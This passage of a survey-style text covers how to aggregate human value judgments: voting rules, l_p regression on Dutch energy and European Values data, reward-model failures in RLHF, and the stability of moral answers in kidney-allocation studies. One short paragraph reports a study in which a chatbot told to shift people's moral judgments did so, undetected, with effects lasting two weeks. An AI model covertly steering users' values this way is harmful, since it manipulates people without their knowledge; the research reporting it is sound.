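- It always produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
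- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition when there is a cycle. The Borda count fails only the fourth. Suppose the 35% in the first row swap privacy and fairness, ranking safety first, fairness second and privacy third. Nobody has changed their mind about safety and fairness, but fairness now gets 132 points while safety still has 102, so the group now ranks fairness above safety.

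The theorem does not imply that cycles are common. Majorities cannot form a cycle if the options lie on a line, for example from strict to loose data protection, and people always prefer options closer to their own ideal.

The theorem also covers only rankings. A rule that uses weights, such as averaging them, can meet the other conditions. But this assumes that a weight of 0.7 means the same thing for everyone, which is hard to check.

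A group may not need a ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats them by majority on average. In the example, the lottery picks safety 36% of the time, fairness 34% and privacy 30%. This might suit a chatbot that can vary its answers, but it would be hard to defend in hiring, where chance would give some applicants less privacy than others.

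### Inferring values from an energy consultation

Researchers have tested aggregation methods on two European datasets. The first comes from the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which consulted residents about energy policy in April and May 2020. The consultation was a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online exercise in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain their choices. The most popular option was for the municipality to take the lead, with an average of 29 points, followed by leaving it to the residents, with 22.

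In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the participants' value rankings from the points and from 3,229 reasons written by 876 participants. The participants had not been asked to rank values themselves. Four annotators had found 18 values in the reasons, and the researchers kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

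One method uses only the points. It treats a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons link the two. A person's score for a value is the sum of the points they gave to the options where it is relevant. For example, someone might give the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Self-determination is relevant to the first, second and fifth options, so that value scores 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70 and leadership 60.

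This method has a built-in bias toward cost-effectiveness. Because that value is relevant to all six options, it gets every point a person assigns, so no other value can score higher.

Liscio and colleagues therefore used the written reasons to correct the scores in three ways:

| Problem | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for different options conflict | A person supports one option because of leadership and another because of self-determination, though both values are relevant to both options | Each option keeps only the value the person mentioned |
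| Reasons conflict with points | A person explains their points for energy storage by cooperation, but their scores put cost-effectiveness higher | Cost-effectiveness no longer counts for storage |
| Two values tie | Leadership and cooperation both score 80, and the person mentions only cooperation | Cooperation ranks higher |

The corrections rest on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide what to do. If so, what they value should appear in their explanations. This is plausible, but people may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention, or give a respectable reason they thought of only after deciding.

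Resolving the conflicts brought the estimates closer to the judgments of human evaluators. Applying all three corrections in sequence worked best.

They also simulated a program that would guess the values behind each written reason and ask participants whether the guesses were right, starting with the people whose points implied a ranking most different from the one their reasons implied. Choosing people this way did not work substantially better than standard methods. Annotators' existing labels stood in for participants' replies, so the test does not show how people would react to a program that questions their consistency.

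### From utilitarian to egalitarian

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, combined 795 of the inferred rankings with a method called l_p regression. The method looks for the group answer that is closest to everyone's individual answers, and a number p determines what "closest" means. If person i's answer is r_i and their influence is w_i, the group answer is the x that minimizes

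(Σ w_i |r_i − x|^p)^(1/p).

Suppose three people with equal influence give privacy weights of 0, 0.1 and 1.

| p | Group weight | Sum of the three distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| Infinity | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

With p = 1, the method minimizes the sum of the distances, which gives the median. The third person could lower their weight from 1 to 0.2 without changing the result. With p = 2, the method gives the average. Higher values of p penalize large distances more. With p = infinity, only the largest distance counts, so the result is halfway between the two extremes and the person in the middle has no influence.

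Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian because it minimizes total disagreement, and p = infinity egalitarian because it minimizes the distance between the result and the person furthest from it. Calling p = 1 utilitarian assumes that a person's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to their distance from the result. If it grew with the square of the distance, so that being twice as far away was four times as bad, the utilitarian choice would be p = 2. Neither dataset includes information about how people's dissatisfaction changes with distance.

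In the energy data, the most useful results come from between the extremes. Each figure is a value's average position in the group ranking, where 1 is the top:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

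In the egalitarian ranking, all five values tie at 3, halfway between 1 and 5, because each came first for at least one person and last for at least one other. Such ties will often happen in a large and diverse population, so the egalitarian extreme may be uninformative about what people want. Cost-effectiveness leads at intermediate p, but part of its lead may come from the bias in how the researchers inferred the rankings.

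They also combined people's views on which values support which options. With p = 2, the result is the share of people who made each link. For example, 45.2% linked leadership to the option where the municipality takes charge, and 39.6% linked self-determination to the option where residents act themselves. With p = 1, every link disappears, because no link had a majority. With p = infinity, every link gets exactly 0.5.

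### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second dataset is the European Values Study, a large survey program on what Europeans believe. Lera-Leri and colleagues treated each of 34 countries as one member of the group. They measured the strength of a country's preference for "religiosity" by the share of its respondents who consider religion important, and its preference for "permissiveness" by the remaining share. This is crude, since a person can care little about religion and still disapprove of divorce. The researchers chose a simple example to illustrate their method, not to describe European values.

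The table shows the group's preference for religiosity. Above 0.5, religiosity wins.

| p | Equal influence for each country | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

If countries count equally, religiosity always wins, though only narrowly when p = 1. If they are weighted by population, permissiveness wins for p = 1 and p = 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain are less religious, but religiosity wins again at p = 3. The same answers can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the researcher weights countries and which p they choose.

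The egalitarian figure is the same in both columns because it depends only on the two most extreme countries, whatever their populations. Georgia has the highest preference for religiosity, at 0.94, and Czechia the lowest, at 0.22, so the halfway point is (0.94 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.58. This is an odd kind of equality, because it protects the countries at the extremes while the other 32 could change their answers considerably without affecting the result.

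The same p can also have different effects on different data. In the energy rankings, the result became practically the same as the egalitarian one only above p = 13, but for the European preferences this happened above p = 6. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the result changes with p before choosing one. This is good advice because they need an ethical argument for their choice only if the order of the values changes from one reasonable p to another, as it does here.

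### Several agreements instead of one

A single group answer may fit nobody well. In the privacy example, the average of 0.37 is far from all three people's views. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes forming several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person has a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own view. The program links people whose views are close enough, then moves each person's position step by step toward the positions of people they are linked to, while also pulling it back toward their original view. It cuts a link when two positions are too far apart and adds one when they come close. People who remain connected share an agreement. With suitable limits, the first two people in the example would settle between 0 and 0.1, and the third would stay alone at 1.

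The researchers applied this to the same two datasets and tried several limits. In the energy data, 876 people formed 45 groups under the strictest limit, then 8, 3 and 1 as the limit loosened. Many of the 45 groups had only one member. With 8 groups, the groups' agreements differed sharply. One group's favorite option was for the municipality to become a national energy supplier, which another group ranked last.

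The European countries formed 11 groups, 2 groups or 1. When there were two, one consisted mainly of Eastern European countries along with Italy and Portugal and leaned toward religiosity, while the mostly Western European group leaned toward permissiveness. (The paper says that the religious group viewed divorce and same-sex parents more favorably, but the country figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published point the other way, so the labels are probably reversed.)

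Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their agreements fit individuals' views much better than a single consensus does. Some of this improvement is inevitable, because splitting people into more groups brings each agreement closer to its members' views. The measure of fit also favors their method over the utilitarian version of l_p regression, because it squares the distance between a person's view and the agreement, while the utilitarian version minimizes unsquared distances.

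The researchers also set the limits on compromise themselves, calculating them from the distances between people's views and giving everyone the same one, so no participant accepted or rejected an agreement. Asking people how far they would compromise would be a natural next step, although they might claim to be less flexible than they are to get an agreement closer to their own view.

Several agreements are useful when different people can have different policies. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could vary its energy policy between areas if one group dominates in each. A kidney exchange cannot do this, because patients with different views about priority compete for the same organs. The groups can still show where people disagree, but somebody must choose one rule.

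### Combining preferences in AI training

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they fit a reward model to raters' choices. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the response instead of learning a separate score for each response.

This can cause the model to overrule a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They tested whether it satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too. Every standard voting rule, including the Borda count, meets this requirement, but the reward model can fail it, both with the Bradley-Terry formula and with a broad class of similar methods.

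In an invented example, four responses differ in detail and clarity. Everyone likes clarity, but 60% of people like detail and 40% strongly dislike it.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 3 | 1 | −0.0001 |

Everyone ranks D above C, but the model scores D lower because the best fit to all the comparisons gives detail a weight of about 0.40 and clarity a weight of about −0.10. A and B differ by only half a point of detail, yet 60% prefer A, so fitting that preference requires a fairly large weight on detail. That weight alone would put B too far ahead of C, since again only 60% prefer B. B is also clearer than C, so a negative weight on clarity narrows the gap.

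The difference between C and D is trivial, but the model would apply the same weights to new responses. A response with no detail and a clarity of 1 would score about 0.10 below C, although everyone would prefer it to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the general proof, which also uses two nearly identical options that everyone ranks the same way.

Ge and colleagues found a second failure. Training can produce a different ranking even when the reward model could express one that agrees with the majority on every pair. They designed a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top, preferring options that beat many others by majority vote, and skips any choice that would overrule a unanimous preference or that no set of feature weights could produce. The rule assumes that each person's own ranking fits some set of weights, which may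 not be true of real preferences.

These results show that failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Halpern and colleagues point out that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, and that many developers train the features along with the weights, which the simple model does not allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) corrects a small error in the original proof and describes later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who found the same failures in some more flexible models. They also found that the model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly, although it can still contradict majorities. This suggests that developers could prevent some failures by choosing more carefully which responses to compare.

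Nasipuri and colleagues also tested a training method that penalizes the model when it contradicts a unanimous or majority preference. On real data that recorded each rater's choices, it reduced such contradictions by about 16% compared with the usual Bradley-Terry training. The problem therefore occurs in practice as well as in theory.

### How many questions each person must answer

Aggregation also depends on how much researchers know about each person. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how many comparisons each person must answer before researchers can tell such cases apart.

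They proved that, with enough people, one comparison per person can identify the response with the highest average value, but not how unequally the benefits are spread. Suppose half of one population loves detailed answers and the other half hates them equally strongly, while a second population is divided in the same way over humor and doesn't care about detail. Any comparison splits both populations 50–50, so one comparison per person cannot distinguish them. Yet a very detailed answer would please half of the first population and annoy the other half, but make no difference to the second population.

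Two comparisons per person are enough to tell the two populations apart. In the first, people who choose the more detailed response once will do so again, while in the second, a person's two choices will be unrelated. A single question about whether people strongly prefer one response can also be enough.

The number of people needed to estimate the average preference grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes about four times as many people. Measuring how widely preferences vary takes only slightly more people, provided each answers two comparisons. In principle, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, but the number of people required quickly becomes impractical.

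The proofs assume that researchers can ask about every combination of features and that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The second assumption is questionable because it gives a person who hardly cares about any of the features as much influence as one who cares deeply. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without such assumptions, researchers generally cannot tell which of two responses has the higher average value from the share of people who prefer each one, because that share, like the kidney scores, does not measure how strong the preferences are.

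Training datasets often do not record which rater gave which answer, so developers who want to measure inequality would need to link each person's answers. The kidney survey collected many choices from each participant, so it could show whether people who favored younger patients also gave lower priority to heavy drinkers.

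## Asking the same people again: do answers last and match stated priorities?

Surveys of values usually ask each person each question once. In the original kidney experiment, for example, the weights came from people who judged every pair of patients once. If the same people would have answered differently a week later, the weights partly depend on when the survey took place.

*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another with more complicated patient descriptions, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons between patients who needed a kidney came up repeatedly.

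The researchers measured response stability, the share of repeated presentations of a question in which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a response stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Stability cannot fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten presentations, because the tosses usually don't split evenly, so a score of 80% is only about 18 points above guessing.

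In the second study, answers to uncontroversial pairs were about 99% stable. For controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time across the two studies, and more often when they found the choice hard or took longer over it. Carelessness probably explains little of this, because people who click without reading would also answer the uncontroversial pairs inconsistently.

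These percentages understate how often a survey would get a different answer on a second try. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, two of their answers will disagree about 26% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85).

### A larger study and a model of each person

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people and asked what happens to an AI model trained on such answers. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, about two days apart on average. Many failed attention checks or dropped out, so the analysis covers only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people were probably more conscientious than the rest, so the results may understate how unstable answers were in the whole group.

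Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in up to eight attributes: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order each time. In the two easiest, seven of the eight attributes favored the same patient. In one of these, the other patient's only advantage was gaining five more years of life. In the two hardest, four attributes favored each patient.

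Average instability ranged from 6 to 20% across pairs and was higher when the attributes conflicted more. People also disagreed more with each other on the pairs they answered less consistently.

A person can give the same answers to six pairs and still change how they decide in general, so Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session, did the same for another session, and checked how often the two models made the same choice on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected for agreement by chance:

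model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

Two sessions would produce somewhat different models even if the person's priorities stayed the same, because 60 noisy answers cannot determine eight weights precisely. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of real change, but the correlation was only −0.12.

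Splitting people at the median of each measure gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few attributes and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more attributes but narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes in much the same way |
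| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many attributes but changed how much each one counted |

The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because a median split always labels about half the people unstable. The model measure also adds up agreement over successive sessions, so people who missed sessions would look less stable than they were unless the researchers adjusted for this.

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone contradicts their usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their priorities will be wrong that often.

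A model that gets worse with time is more worrying, because constant noise would not cause this. For the least stable group, error rose significantly after training in three of the four sessions tested, but the increase was modest. The published regressions, which cover two of the three kinds of model, imply that error rose by at most about four percentage points for one kind and seven for the other between the tenth comparison after training and the last.

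### Telling a change of mind from noise

Whether an AI system should follow a person's new answer depends on why the person changed it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. A system should learn from the legitimate changes and ignore the rest.

They argue that instability is not just random noise, since it increases with the difficulty of the choice, the number of attributes a person uses and the time they take. But random noise would also produce the link with difficulty. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients are far apart might choose the same patient 88% of the time, while a person whose scores are close might do so 62% of the time. The second person would be less consistent even if their priorities never changed.

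Response stability cannot distinguish a change of mind from noise or indecision either, because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses patient A six times and then patient B four times seems to have changed their mind, but they score 60%, just like someone who switches back and forth and ends up with the same totals.

The overall stability score combines repeated answers from the same session with those from different sessions, but the design would allow the two to be compared. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes, so two different answers within one session are unlikely to reflect much new thinking. If answers from different sessions disagree more often than answers from the same session, the excess is a better estimate of real change than the overall score.

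The people who steadily came to rely on one attribute may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot show which, and call for data on people's reasons.

The earlier study *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked people three times, about a week apart, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Of the 288 people in the first two rounds, an average of 14% per dilemma moved from one side of the scale to the other. Their answers moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small adjustment near the middle.

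In the third round, the odds of switching sides again were about five times as high for people who had already switched on that dilemma. If they had reasoned their way to a new view, they should have kept it. People who said, when asked, that they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. People may forget why they changed their minds, but both results suggest that most of the switches were not reasoned.

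A change can last without being reasoned, however. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change judgments, and participants did not notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them. A test that checks only whether answers last would count these shifts as genuine changes of mind.

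### Whether noise averages out

Someone who only wants to know what a group thinks might reply that individual inconsistency doesn't matter, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This is partly right. Suppose 60% of people really favor fairness over privacy, 40% favor privacy, and everyone answers against their own view 15% of the time. The share who choose fairness is then

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57.

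The lead shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the order stays the same as long as everyone has the same error rate and it is below 50%. With this kind of noise, a survey needs more people, because it takes about twice as many to distinguish 57–43 from a tie as to distinguish 60–40 from one.

Errors in people's answers distort weights more than rankings. If 80% of people truly prefer one patient, the odds are 4 to 1. If 15% of answers are errors, only 71% of people choose that patient, and the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers would put the two patients too close together. Because people make more errors on hard comparisons, the model would also shrink some gaps more than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the model for AI training in which the chance of a reversed answer depends on the question.

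Errors can change which option has the majority if they are more common on one side. The table shows how often supporters of the more popular option would have to answer against their own view for that option to lose its lead, assuming supporters of the other option never did.

| True support for the more popular option | Error rate at which it loses its lead |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4% |
| 55% | 9% |
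| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |

In the 60% case, the required errors are only 10% of all answers, at the low end of what Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial pairs. Instability at the level they observed could therefore reverse a fairly clear majority, but only if nearly all the errors went the same way.

That is an extreme assumption, but errors can favor one side even when nothing pushes people in that direction. Suppose 60% of people mildly favor fairness and choose it 75% of the time, while the other 40% strongly favor privacy and choose it 98% of the time. Fairness then gets 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 46% of the choices, and loses. This result is a mistake if the survey is meant to measure how many people lean each way, but some designers might want it because it gives more influence to those who care more.

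Respondents who have no view can also make answers one-sided. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange with a chatbot, and judged that in 25 of them there was nothing to have a stable opinion about. One person had rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. If such people answer at random, they only pull the result toward a tie. But if 20% of respondents have no view and all choose privacy because the wording hints at it, a 60–40 lead for fairness among the rest becomes a 48–52 loss overall.

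Some evidence suggests that people who answer less consistently also tend to answer in a particular direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points lower for harm, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Again, the less consistent raters may simply hold different views. To show that mistakes tend to go in one direction, researchers would have to compare each person's unusual answers with their usual ones.

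Repeated questions make this possible and also reduce noise. If each answer has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of a person's three answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the person has changed their mind, the majority answer may be out of date.

### Whether stated priorities are more stable

If answers about particular cases fluctuate, researchers might prefer to ask people directly what matters to them. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in their own words how they wanted an AI system to behave. About 22 months later, 92% agreed that their description still represented their preferences. But they could see the old description when they answered, and it is easy for people to agree with a reasonable statement they wrote themselves. Asking them to write a new description first would have been a harder test.

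Answers were less stable in blind retests. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare their dilemmas with a questionnaire that asks how far people agree with general moral statements. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.66 for the dilemmas. For the questionnaire's fairness score, it was 0.68 in one study and 0.46 in another, so people's agreement with general statements was not clearly more stable than their judgments about cases.

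### Whether stated priorities predict choices

A stable priority is of little use to a designer if it does not match the decisions people would make. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rate how much each attribute had influenced their choices, rank all eight attributes, and describe their strategy. They compared these reports with each attribute's importance in models fitted to that person's choices.

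For the ratings, the mismatch was largest among the people with the most stable answers. They appeared to use very few attributes but reported that more mattered. They may have overestimated how many they took into account, though the rating format could also explain the mismatch. Suppose someone decides entirely by years of life gained, but rates its influence 3, another attribute 2, and the remaining six 1 each. Years of life then make up 3/11, or 27%, of the stated importance but 100% of the importance in the model, even though the person rated the right attribute highest.

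The ranks and written strategies matched the choices about equally well in every group, with no significant difference between groups. The match could still have been poor in all of them.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, did the reverse and used stated priorities to predict choices. They had 40 people, about half of them students, rate the importance of curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness in their daily lives from 0 to 1. After three practice questions, participants could revise their ratings. They then read 11 everyday scenarios and ranked four to six possible actions in each. In one, the participant has just poured the last of the orange juice when a roommate looks over. The options include sharing it, drinking it and apologizing later, and playing rock-paper-scissors for it.

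The researchers had trained a program on thousands of scenarios to estimate how much an action promotes or harms each of the six values. To predict a person's ranking, the program combined these estimates with the person's ratings, so an action promoting fairness scored higher for someone who cared about fairness. It then compared the actions two at a time and ranked them by how strongly each was favored over the others.

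Luo and colleagues scored each predicted ranking by averaging its overlap with the actual ranking in the top one, the top two and so on down the list. If a prediction swaps the first two of four actions and gets the rest right, the overlaps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 75%. The last overlap is always 1, so even a poor prediction scores above zero. Random rankings would score about 60% on these 11 lists and get the first choice right about 21% of the time.

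| Method | Similarity of rankings | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 60% | about 21% |
| Program without personal ratings | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-5 with personal ratings | 69% | 38% |
| Program with personal ratings | 73% | 46% |

The ratings clearly helped. With them, the program scored about a third of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction on both measures, though it still got the first choice wrong more often than right.

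Several features of the study make the match look better than it might be elsewhere. The researchers told participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, which people do not necessarily do in daily life. They also chose how much weight the program gives to personal ratings partly because that weight fitted human choices best. The version without ratings treated all six values as equally important, so some of the improvement from adding ratings may come from priorities that most participants shared, such as a high regard for happiness, rather than from differences between them. Giving the program the group's average ratings, or another participant's, would show how much each person's own answers add.

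But 46% may be closer to the best achievable result than it seems. Nobody ranked the same actions twice, so some of the wrong predictions could involve choices that participants would not have repeated.

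## When people cannot choose, or care about the whole rule

Answers that look like noise can come from a way of deciding that the researchers' model cannot represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, looked for such cases by interviewing 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. They discussed which attributes of a patient should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained why. The interviewers built one pair from attributes the participant had called relevant. The other two came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to them.

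Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute as more than a simple quantity. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four considered waiting time mainly once it reached about five years. They had heard at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

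### A threshold that no weights can fit

Many models of such choices multiply each attribute by a weight and add up the results. Suppose someone treats having any dependents as worth six extra years of life and ignores how many there are.

| Patient A | Patient B | Choice | What a weighted sum requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 10 years gained | No dependents, 15 years gained | A | Each dependent is worth more than 5 years |
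| 3 dependents, 10 years gained | 1 dependent, 15 years gained | B | Each dependent is worth less than 2.5 years |

No weight meets both requirements, so a program that assumes a weighted sum will get at least one of these pairs wrong. Its designers may then conclude that a consistent person answered carelessly.

Replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no entry would work for this person but not for people who care about the number. Two interviewees thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar. Keswani and colleagues conclude that each person may need a separate model, with its own thresholds and way of combining attributes.

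Weighted sums may still be a reasonable approximation. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said that weighting the attributes and adding them up came closest to what they did, although they could not give exact weights. The interviews do not show how many choices a weighted sum would get wrong.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One first said that a patient's working hours should not count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Unlike most of the switches that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recorded, this one came with a reason, though being asked to explain may have prompted it.

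Six of the 20 participants lacked confidence in their decisions. In one pair, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life and a patient without dependents would gain 20. Twelve participants chose the patient with the dependent, including one who added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another participant felt indecisive and decided only by the years gained. An ordinary survey would record both answers as clear votes. With only 20 people and deliberately difficult pairs, the interviews cannot show how common such doubts are.

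### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who have several priorities. A priority in the model is a standard, such as "save as many people as possible" or "spread harm proportionately", for judging a whole decision rule. Each priority has a weight and a ranking of all the possible rules.

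Suppose a researcher asks which of two people a program should save in one case. For each priority, the respondent compares two rules that differ only in that case. The question doesn't specify what the rules do in other cases, so the respondent has to consider the possibilities and combine them, for instance by averaging. The respondent then adds up the weighted evidence for saving each person and keeps the two totals separate. If one total is clearly larger, the respondent can choose. If both are small, the respondent is indifferent, and if both are large and close together, the respondent is in conflict.

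Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model under two conditions. What each priority implies for one case must not depend on the decisions in other cases, and the respondent must always be able to choose, even when the evidence is weak or nearly balanced. Then only the difference between the two totals matters, each option can have a single score, and any hesitation is random error. Researchers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices assume both conditions.

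### Priorities about the whole rule

Giving priority to equality violates the condition about other cases. Suppose a program must give each of two food parcels to either Ana or Ben, and researchers ask Ana's cousin what it should do. The cousin gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. The equality score depends on how much the worse-off person gets, and the family score is the share of parcels that go to Ana.

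| First parcel | Second parcel | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ana | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cousin would be happiest if Ana and Ben got one parcel each. But in a pairwise comparison, the cousin considers only one parcel at a time. Giving the first parcel to Ana is equal if Ben gets the second, and giving it to Ben is equal if Ana gets the second. These possibilities cancel out, so the cousin chooses Ana out of a mild concern for family. The same thing happens with the second parcel. A program that learns from these answers will give both parcels to Ana, for a total of 0.10 when 0.95 was possible.

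Someone who cared only about family would also say Ana both times. The cousin might answer less reliably, but researchers could not distinguish this from ordinary carelessness. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out this way, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal how much weight it has.

If the possibilities do not fully cancel out, the answers can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a city is building two waste plants, and a resident wants each district to bear harm in proportion to its population, 55% for the north and 45% for the south. Flanigan and Si measure unfairness by adding up the squared differences between each group's actual share and its proper share. Putting both plants in the south scores 2 × 0.55² = 0.605, both in the north 2 × 0.45² = 0.405, and one in each district 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

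Researchers now ask the resident where the first plant should go. If the second will be in the south, choosing the north reduces unfairness by 0.60. If the second will be in the north, choosing the south reduces it by 0.40. On average, the north looks slightly better, and the same is true when they ask about the second plant. The program therefore puts both plants in the north, and 55% of the population bears all the harm.

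Many common ideas of fairness concern the whole rule. Someone may want applicants who differ only in ethnicity to get the same decision without having a view on whether any particular applicant should get an interview. The usual check on hiring software compares the interview rates of two groups, which also depend on all the decisions together. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, a respondent could prefer the younger patient in every pair and still object to the resulting gap in match rates, but the survey had no question about that gap.

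The exact cancellation in the parcel example depends on people giving equal consideration to everything the rule might do elsewhere. Real respondents may have something more specific in mind. If the cousin assumes that Ben usually goes without, for example, equality will affect the answer. Researchers unaware of this assumption might conclude that the cousin simply prefers Ben.

One remedy is to ask about whole rules, for instance by showing people what share of kidneys each age group would get under different policies. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning these into formulas, and then using pairwise comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not tested this, and priorities that cancel out completely would still require other kinds of questions. Turning words into formulas is also difficult. "Save as many people as possible" could mean choosing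 the larger group as often as possible or choosing it every time without exception, and the respondent may not know which they mean.

### Conflict and indifference

People can also be unable to choose when all their priorities concern only the case at hand. Flanigan and Si imagine a runaway trolley that will hit either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. Here, strong concern for family conflicts with strong concern for the number of lives lost. Choosing whether to hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag may be equally hard, but only because nothing important depends on the choice.

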